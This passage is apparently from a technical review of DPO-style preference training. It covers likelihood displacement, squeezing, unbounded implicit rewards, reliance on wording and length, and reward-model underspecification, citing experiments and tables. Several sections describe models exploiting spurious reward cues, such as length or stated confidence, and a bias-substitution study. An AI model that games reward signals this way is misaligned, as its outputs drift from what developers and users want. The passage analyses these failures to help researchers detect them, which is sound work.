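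On AlpacaEval, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the UltraFeedback data and then fell sharply. PEPO's rose and stayed up when the number of models was large enough, which meant two or three. The best win rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

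A range of other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so the guarantees for χPO and for DPO with an SFT term do not apply here. PEPO's guarantee does not really apply either, because these experiments combined the models token by token, which is a faster approximation to the method in the proof. The proof also treats every response to every prompt as a separate entry in a table, and the amount of data it requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. For ordinary text, that is more comparisons than anyone could collect. Since nothing in the table carries over from one prompt to another, the guarantee also does not cover prompts that are missing from the data.

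## How training can make the preferred answers less likely

DPO can lower its loss on a pair while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the name "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of preferred responses while preference training reduces the loss. The lost probability goes to other responses, and whether this is harmful depends on which ones.

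### What one training step does to a pair

Let g⁺ be the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x), the direction in which a change to the model's weights raises the preferred response's log-probability fastest. Let g⁻ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻. If the step is small, it changes the two log-probabilities by about

preferred: s · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻ )

rejected: s · ( g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² ),

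where s is the learning rate times β · σ(−m). The difference between them grows by s · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, so the step always helps the loss. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever the overlap g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². With ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and an overlap of 5, the preferred response falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4.

The overlap is large when the two responses depend on the weights in similar ways. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A network that learns to label one image as a 4 also becomes more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. In a preference pair, the update that makes the rejected response less likely also pushes down the probability of a preferred response that resembles it.

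### Displacement with one-word answers

Researchers had earlier attributed the drop in the preferred answers' probability to long responses, conflicting training examples or models that were too small. Razin, Malladi and colleagues removed the first two factors by using one-token responses and running DPO on one prompt at a time, after brief SFT on the preferred tokens. In each prompt, the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

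| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% → 27% | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 77% | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
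| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the drop in a preferred answer's probability is a poor measure of the harm. Llama's "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but that probability went to tokens such as lowercase "yes", a shift that Razin, Malladi and colleagues class as benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it say "Yes".

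In Im and Li's simplified model, training on a single pair always makes the preferred token more likely, because the prompt's embedding stays fixed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues let training change the embedding too. The embedding then moves in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, and any other token whose vector points that way becomes more likely.

Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a token is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −3. "No" minus "Never" is +2, so training moves the embedding in the affirmative direction. If it moves by 1.5 and nothing else changes, the tokens' scores change by +1.5, −1.5 and −4.5:

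| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10% | 70% |
| "No" | 85% | 30% |
| "Never" | 5% | 0.1% |

"No" used to be 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 340 times as likely, so the pair looks like a success. (Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps "No", so displacement occurs only when the effect through the embedding is stronger.)

### A model trained to refuse that refuses less

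The same thing happened with full sentences when Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled them as refusals or not, and refusals counted as better. Where both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the preferred one. Training made refusals rarer:

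| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Lowering the probability of one refusal made refusals in general less likely and answers that complied more likely.

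To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a model reads a response, it computes an embedding at each position, from which it predicts the next token. If H⁺ is the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

The CHES score follows the one-step condition but uses embeddings in place of gradients. The higher the score, the more the preferred response's probability should fall. The exact theoretical result has a separate coefficient for each pair of positions, but these are mostly positive in practice, and CHES sets them all to one.

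To test the CHES score, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The higher a set's scores, the more displacement it caused, and training on low-scoring pairs even made the preferred responses more likely. An earlier paper had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other as a warning sign, but this count barely predicted displacement. A longer rejected response raises the raw CHES score because nearly all the embeddings have positive inner products with each other, so the researchers filtered with a version that corrects for length.

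In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Training on the full dataset with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

Filtering with CHES discarded 85% to 95% of the dataset, which is a serious drawback. Most of the discarded pairs consisted of two refusals or two harmful answers, so a developer who already has refusal labels might get much of the benefit by dropping those pairs directly. CHES is more useful for datasets without such labels.

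### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also occur when the two responses are not especially similar. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Training against a token lowers its score in proportion to one minus its probability. It also raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability of the token being raised, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase.

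Suppose there are four tokens, A to D, and D has a probability of only 2%. A training step of size 1 that pushes D down lowers its score by 0.98 and raises the scores of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.13.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69.6% | 45.1% |
| B | 25% | 20.4% | 36.0% |
| C | 13% | 9.4% | 16.6% |
| D | 2% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

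D's probability was already low, so it fell by only 1.5 points. A's rose by 9.6 points, mostly at the expense of B and C, which the training did not penalize. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the distribution is peaked. Lowering the probability of a likely token, as in the last column, spreads that probability over the other tokens.

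DPO also pushes the preferred token up. If C were preferred to D at the same position, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel, and C would rise to 29%. The squeeze can therefore occur only after the two responses have diverged, when the pushes apply to tokens that follow different text. Because the same weights process both texts, the sharpening can spread to the preferred response.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. They tracked the preferred and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and other texts. All of these became less likely during DPO, and rephrasings of the rejected response fell faster than those of the preferred one. To see where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability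 of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This total shows how concentrated the model's predictions had become, which is also relevant to output diversity. It is not the probability of an answer the model would write, because each token is predicted from the preferred text before it rather than from the model's own earlier choices.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also reports squeezing in models that take images as well as text, and attributes it to rejected responses that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. DPO's factor σ(−m) is meant to weaken the push on such pairs, but it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Even a rejected response that the reference model would almost never write therefore starts with the full push. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links squeezing to phrase repetition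 in some fine-tuned models.

If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeeze, on-policy data should reduce it, because a policy's own responses tend to have high probability under that policy. This may be part of why on-policy training works better. But on-policy data does not prevent interference between similar responses. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, and two samples from one model are more likely to resemble each other than responses from different sources.

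### Implicit rewards without a limit

DPO's loss sets no limit on how wide the margin can grow. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that most preference datasets label each pair only once. The preferred response therefore appears to win every time. Under Bradley–Terry, a win probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, so the difference between the implicit rewards keeps growing during training.

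β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but it only affects how quickly the policy moves, so it does not prevent this. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 already requires the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, and the loss would still be slightly lower at a margin of 6. If every response appears in only one pair and the model can adjust each probability freely, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the preferred responses' probabilities stay above zero, even if they are tiny.

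Fisch and colleagues use a very simple model to show where the lost probability can go. The model ignores word order and gives each word a single score. Suppose its vocabulary is five words, all equally likely at first, and it is trained to prefer "the film was good" to "the film was bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". Once each score has changed by 3, the preferred sentence is about 400 times as likely as the rejected one, but its probability has fallen from 0.16% to 0.007%. The probability of "good good good good" has risen from 0.16% to 57%. A real language model takes account of word order, so this example illustrates what the training rewards but doesn't predict how a real model will behave.

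Their remedy is to give the margin a finite target. They train an explicit reward model on the pairs, then train the policy to match its scores by minimising

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m )²,

where m is now the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. If the reward model puts y₁ ahead by 1.5, then 1.5 is the best margin, and going further raises the loss. They call this distillation. A more cautious version uses five reward models and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

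On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the gain was small. The cautious version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 65.6% for simple distillation and 64.2% for DPO. When simple distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. Distillation helped more on Reddit summaries when the researchers skewed the training pairs towards shorter summaries but the judge still favoured longer ones. In that setting, all the distilled policies did better than DPO and IPO, and the five-model version usually did best.

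Limiting the margin does not by itself stop displacement, since both responses can become less likely and still have a margin of 1.5 between them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues also saw displacement under IPO, whose loss has a fixed target margin. Fisch and colleagues prove that distilling the true reward leads to the right policy when the training pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does.

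### Unstable gradients and unfamiliar problems

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue that DPO's gradients become unbalanced as training goes on. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

(gradient for y⁻) / (gradient for y⁺) = −π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x).

If the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the gradient for the rejected response is 100 times as large. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit (for β below 1), and the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up only suppressing rejected responses, which also makes similar preferred responses less likely and shifts probability to unseen text.

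The imbalance depends partly on whether the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities or log-probabilities. A fixed change in probability is proportionally much larger for a very unlikely response than for a likely one. With respect to log-probabilities, the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses are equal in size and opposite in sign. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the gradients for individual token scores are on the same scale, and suggest that the problem arises over whole sequences.

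Their experiments are useful whether or not one accepts the theory, because they include unfamiliar problems. They trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on pairs of solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, then tested them on held-out MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a dataset the models had not been trained on. The pairs came from different sources. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

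| Preferred / rejected solutions from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B / Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B / Qwen 7B | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset / Qwen 7B | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

For the 33B model, all four kinds of pair improved the MATH score by similar amounts, but two of them made the model clearly worse on the unfamiliar problems. A developer who checked only held-out MATH problems would have missed this. Pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B gave the best or joint best result in every column, although in the 13B model's case it was learning from a larger model in the same family rather than from its own samples.

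Yan and colleagues argue that these pairs worked well because the likelihood of the rejected responses fell slowly, and it did fall most slowly with these pairs. The other results don't fit this explanation well. In the 13B model, the likelihood of the rejected responses fell most when dataset solutions were paired against Baichuan's, yet this gave the second-best SuperCLUE score. It fell much less when dataset solutions were paired against Qwen's, which gave the worst score.

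### When a falling probability is harmless

In both models, the average log-probability per token of the preferred responses fell only in the most successful setting, where Baichuan2-33B had written both responses, and rose in the other three. This result is even harder to reconcile with the view that displacement is a fault.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues explain why some fall is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so these responses look roughly like samples from the reference model. The average change in their log-probability is then approximately

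E[ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) ] ≈ −KL( π₀ ‖ π ),

which is zero if the policy has not moved and negative if it has. Suppose the preferred responses to a prompt are half A and half B, and the reference model writes each half the time. A policy that learns to write A 80% of the time has made A more likely, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen by 0.22.

In their experiments with Reddit summaries, win rate first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then declined once the fall passed a certain point. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The argument is about an average and assumes that SFT has taught the reference model to imitate the preferred responses well. It does not show that any particular fall is safe. In the refusal experiment, the average also fell, and the models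 became less safe.

The push against rejected responses may also help. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates it from the push towards preferred ones. The downward push had no clear role in shaping the model's final results on familiar data, but it did play a role on unfamiliar data late in training. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

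Displacement is therefore harmless when the probability goes to responses that are as good as the preferred one, such as a rewording or a better answer that the dataset lacks. Razin, Malladi and colleagues think this harmless kind is common in general instruction following, where DPO has often improved models. The danger is greatest when both responses in a pair have the property the developer wants, such as when both are refusals, because training then pushes against that property. The preferred response's log-probability falls in both the harmless and harmful cases, so a developer has to sample answers from the trained model to see what replaced it.

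### Changes that protect the preferred answers

Besides adding an SFT term, researchers have tried changes aimed at the rejected response or at whatever gains from the squeeze.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. Teaching a model responses that the next stage will discourage seems perverse, but it makes the rejected ones likely enough to push down without much squeezing. Two models served as judges and compared the result with ordinary SFT followed by the same DPO:

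| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The method does slightly worse than the baseline at first and better later, as the theory predicts, but the judges disagree about how much better. It also relies on the rejected responses being reasonable answers. If they were harmful, the first stage would teach the model to produce them.

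Yan and colleagues instead use a smaller β for the rejected response than for the preferred one, 0.08 against 0.1. With this change, the 33B model's rate of full marks rose from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE and from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH. SuperCLUE has 1,072 problems, so the one-point gain there could be due to chance. In a separate poem-writing test, lowering the rejected response's β much below 0.08 made the results worse.

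*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps DPO's loss but changes how training minimises it. It studies squeezing in the same simplified softmax setting and proposes a method for finding solutions where small changes to the token scores do not raise the loss much.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, June 2026) proposes a method called DPOP. The reference model answers each training prompt by always choosing its most likely next token, and DPOP adds a penalty on the probability of that answer to the DPO loss. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and in the best version it grows with the difference between their log-probabilities. Since the penalised answer is a likely one, lowering its probability should spread probability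 out, as lowering the probability of A did in the four-token example.

Sun compared DPOP with DPO and two of its variants on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives win rates corrected for length, in per cent.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | DPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.8 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT | 66.9 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

DPOP beats the best alternative by 2.3 points on Llama and 3.3 on Gemma. These margins probably overstate its advantage, because Sun chose its settings by their scores on the same benchmark. The form of the penalty also matters, since one of the three that Sun tried on Llama scored slightly below plain DPO. Sun did not test reasoning, factual accuracy or safety. A reference model's top answer is often good, and Sun acknowledges that the method cannot detect when that answer should be left alone.

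## Reliance on wording and length instead of meaning

DPO's implicit reward comes from the probability of an answer's exact text, so two answers that mean the same thing can get very different rewards. An explicit reward model computes a single score from its internal representation of the whole answer. This difference may explain why explicit reward models usually do better than DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar pairs of answers, even though the two do about equally well on familiar ones.

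### How large the difference is

Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy, and used the policy's implicit reward to rank responses. They tested the explicit and implicit rewards on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets with different prompts and responses. The table shows their results averaged over the nine combinations.

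| | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on familiar pairs, so neither kind had an advantage. It won more than 90% on unfamiliar pairs, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. But both kinds lost over 10 points going from familiar to unfamiliar pairs, and switching to an explicit model avoids only about a fifth of that loss.

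The 90% figure seems to count averages over several test datasets. Lin and colleagues also report results for Gemma 2B on each unfamiliar dataset separately, and the explicit model was ahead in 11 of 15 cases. The implicit reward trained on Chatbot Arena scored about a point higher than the explicit model on two other chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. When trained on Anthropic's dialogues, the implicit reward scored 5 points lower than the explicit model on Nectar.

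They also tested prompt shift and response shift separately, with Gemma 2B only, and the explicit model was more accurate under both.

The choice of reward also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues started with Gemma 2B trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and had it write eight responses to each prompt in a new set. They used one of the two rewards to pick the best and worst responses, trained on the resulting pairs, and repeated the process. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit reward and to 11.13% with the implicit one. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this one experiment is only modest evidence.

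### How one training step changes the score of an unseen response

Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause by working out how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. Let h(x, y) be the embedding that the network computes from a prompt and a response. An explicit reward model multiplies it by a vector of weights u, so that r(x, y) = u · h(x, y). If training changes only u, one step changes the unseen response's reward by

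s · h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ),

where s is the learning rate times σ(−m). The reward rises if the unseen response's embedding is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The words themselves matter only through the embeddings, which tend to capture meaning.

For the implicit reward, suppose that training changes only the matrix that turns embeddings into token scores. A small step then changes the reward by about

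s · β² · ( A(y⁺) − A(y⁻) ),

where A(y) compares every token k of the unseen response with every token l of the training response y:

A(y) = Σ over k and l of w(k, l) · [ h(x′, y′ before k) · h(x, y before l) ].

The embeddings are still there, but each comparison now has a weight w(k, l) that depends on the exact tokens:

w(k, l) = (1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p(y′ₖ) − p′(yₗ) + Σ over tokens t of p(t) · p′(t).

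Here p is the model's next-token distribution at position l of the training response, and p′ is the one at position k of the unseen response. The weight is always positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms would be. Training on one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of another phrasing of the same answer.

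Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 40%, "No" 10% and "Never" 10%. It takes one training step on a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No". For the explicit model, suppose the embeddings have a single coordinate for agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "Sure" at 0.9, "Never" at −0.9 and "No" at −1. The table gives the changes in reward; its two columns use different units.

| Response | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
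|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (preferred in training) | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| "No" (rejected in training) | −2.0 | −1.3 |
| "Sure" (unseen) | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| "Never" (unseen) | −1.8 | −0.3 |

Both models learn the training pair. The explicit model also learns to prefer "Sure" to "Never", while the implicit model lowers the reward for both by the same amount and so doesn't learn which is better.

Theorem 2 in the paper generalises this example, under restrictive assumptions:

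- The embeddings stay fixed during training.
- Every response in training and testing is a single token, and no test response appears in the training data.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly, and the learning rate is small.

The implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on the test pairs, however long training lasts (a tie counts as half correct). The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that u⋆, the shortest vector that separates every training pair by a margin of at least 1, ranks correctly. This guarantee is useful only if the embeddings of good answers differ from those of bad answers in a consistent direction.

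Im and Li's more encouraging result for DPO relies on similar assumptions, but it covers only answers that also appeared in training. In real training the embeddings change too, and Theorem 2 does not show how much of a preference they carry over to new words.

### Reworded answers

Razin, Lin and colleagues tested the prediction with all the weights free to change, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and the agreeing response was preferred in every pair. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on these pairs, then tested them on the same responses and on paraphrases.

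| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

New prompts did not reduce the accuracy of either kind of reward. Rewording the answers left the explicit model's accuracy unchanged but almost completely reversed the implicit reward's ranking, putting its accuracy below the 50% of Theorem 2. The negative weights for synonyms may explain this, since they lower the reward for paraphrased agreement and raise it for paraphrased disagreement.

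A training set of eight fixed sentences is extreme, because a model can fit it by learning to recognise particular strings. More varied pairs seem to do less damage. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, rephrasings of the rejected response lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred one, so the implicit reward moved in the right direction on average.

It is also unclear how much this failure affects what a DPO policy writes. A policy that has learned to say "I agree" in one way may still answer well, even if it ranks two paraphrases wrongly. The failure matters more when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new responses, as Lin and colleagues did in their repeated training.

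*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a workshop paper, favours the rival explanation that writing good answers is harder than judging them, but the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against this. The paper also attributes the problem to DPO training token probabilities directly when the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. It reports that implicit rewards improve when they are computed from raw token scores instead of log-probabilities. This would not help in the setting of Theorem 2, where training never changes the raw scores of unseen tokens.

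Explicit models also differ from implicit ones in using only the final embedding and in having no reference model. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested whether these differences caused the gap by training explicit models on the embeddings at every position and implicit models without the reference model. They found that the differences did not account for the gap.

### A change of subject

Larger tests on ordinary data gave more mixed results. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. To test the models on reworded chat responses, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

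| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

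The fifth row supports their explanation most clearly. The subject stayed the same but the solutions came from a different source, and the implicit reward fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance while the explicit reward did not fall at all. The reworded chat is weaker support because the explicit reward, though more accurate there, lost 8.7 points from rewording and the implicit reward lost only 4.4. This row supports the explanation only if the researchers are right that held-out chat responses already differ from the training responses mainly in wording, so that the implicit reward had lost accuracy before the rewording.

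When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward did 10 points better. The researchers do not know why implicit rewards sometimes do better when the subject changes. The two models tied in the last row only because both were guessing.

This limits the claim by Lin and colleagues without overturning it. Their main tests moved between chat, question answering and summarisation, where a new dataset brings new writing styles but requires much the same kind of judgement. Reliance on wording would hurt most in such shifts. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4%, while two explicit models of similar size averaged 61.9% and 70.0%. These results fit this pattern, although the models also differed in their training data.

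The two studies conflict on two points. The first is reasoning. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%, the opposite of what Razin, Lin and colleagues found with the same training data and partly the same test. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model did better, scoring 73.6% against 62.0% for the explicit one. The second conflict is over familiar chat, where Lin and colleagues found little difference between the two models. The studies used different base models and training settings, and nobody has established which of these differences matters.

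A test may fail to reveal that a reward depends on formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every preferred solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward that favours boxes would score well on these pairs even if it didn't depend on the mathematics at all.

### Length as a cue

Researchers have studied length more than any other cue, since it is easy to measure and people often prefer the longer of two answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how closely DPO's implicit reward follows it. They had each trained model respond to held-out prompts and fitted the equation

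log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = a · (length of y) + error,

where a is a constant. They then recorded R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length explains.

Length explained much more of the variation for Pythia 1B than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was small. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest features first. If so, weak models and models early in training would rely on such cues the most, which is encouraging for today's larger models.

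However, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it would correlate somewhat with length even if the model had learned nothing about length. If training made every token 1% more likely, a 100-token response would get a log-ratio of about 1 and a 200-token response about 2. Differences in R² between models are therefore more informative than any single value.

When they added a term to DPO's loss to discourage the 2.8-billion-parameter model from using length, its win rate still rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The correction may even have made the fall worse, and at small KL budgets the corrected model had a lower win rate than ordinary DPO. They conclude that length is only one of the cues that the training exploits.

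In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a developer removes one cue and leaves the others. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with a strong explicit reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The table compares results with no penalty to those with the largest penalty, averaged over four runs.

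| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think the optimisation shifted from length to confidence, because expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to score them low. But the shift in confidence is small and may not explain the 15-point drop in accuracy. Shorter answers could also be less accurate for other reasons.

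They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot reveal this kind of failure, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed and varies only the starting policy. The correction helps with some starting policies and does harm with others, but the test result is always the same. To detect the failure, a developer therefore has to train or sample with the corrected reward and measure several cues in the output. They surveyed 30 published methods, and in no case was enough reported to rule out that the method had replaced one bias with another.

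Length bias can also reverse. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing incorrect answers with short and padded versions of correct ones. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several recent ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent that, were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

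Their remedy works on the embedding. They average the embeddings of padded answers, subtract the average for short ones, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. They then replace each embedding h with

h − (p · h) · p,

which removes everything that lies along p before the model computes its score. This reduced the bias on length and on expressions of doubt with little effect on benchmark accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a preference for particular models' styles, which do not seem to lie along a single direction. When Lamparth and colleagues later used the corrected reward models to choose among sampled answers, the correction helped with four of the five.

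### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

If several cues predict the labels equally well, the training data cannot determine which of them a reward model will use. This is called underspecification. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured it by pretraining the language model T5 five times with different random seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same preference data. The 25 resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on pairs similar to the training data. For Reddit summaries at the largest model size, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

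The reward models disagreed much more about new responses. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time. Some of these differing picks must have been nearly equal in quality. But models with other pretraining seeds gave the picks clearly lower scores than the model that had chosen them, so part of each high score reflected that model's own errors. Disagreement grew further during RLHF, especially with a weak KL penalty.

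An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Preference pairs determine only differences in reward, so each model could add its own constant to all its scores on a prompt, making the median or minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. The table shows how often the best of several sampled summaries beat one from the SFT model, according to a larger reward model.

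| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, fine-tuned separately | 87.3% |
| Five pretrained separately | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data and could share the ensemble's errors, but ensembles also did better than single reward models when a separate language model was used as the judge. Separate pretraining helped more because it made the members' errors less alike. But it is far more expensive, and most developers start all their reward models from one pretrained model.

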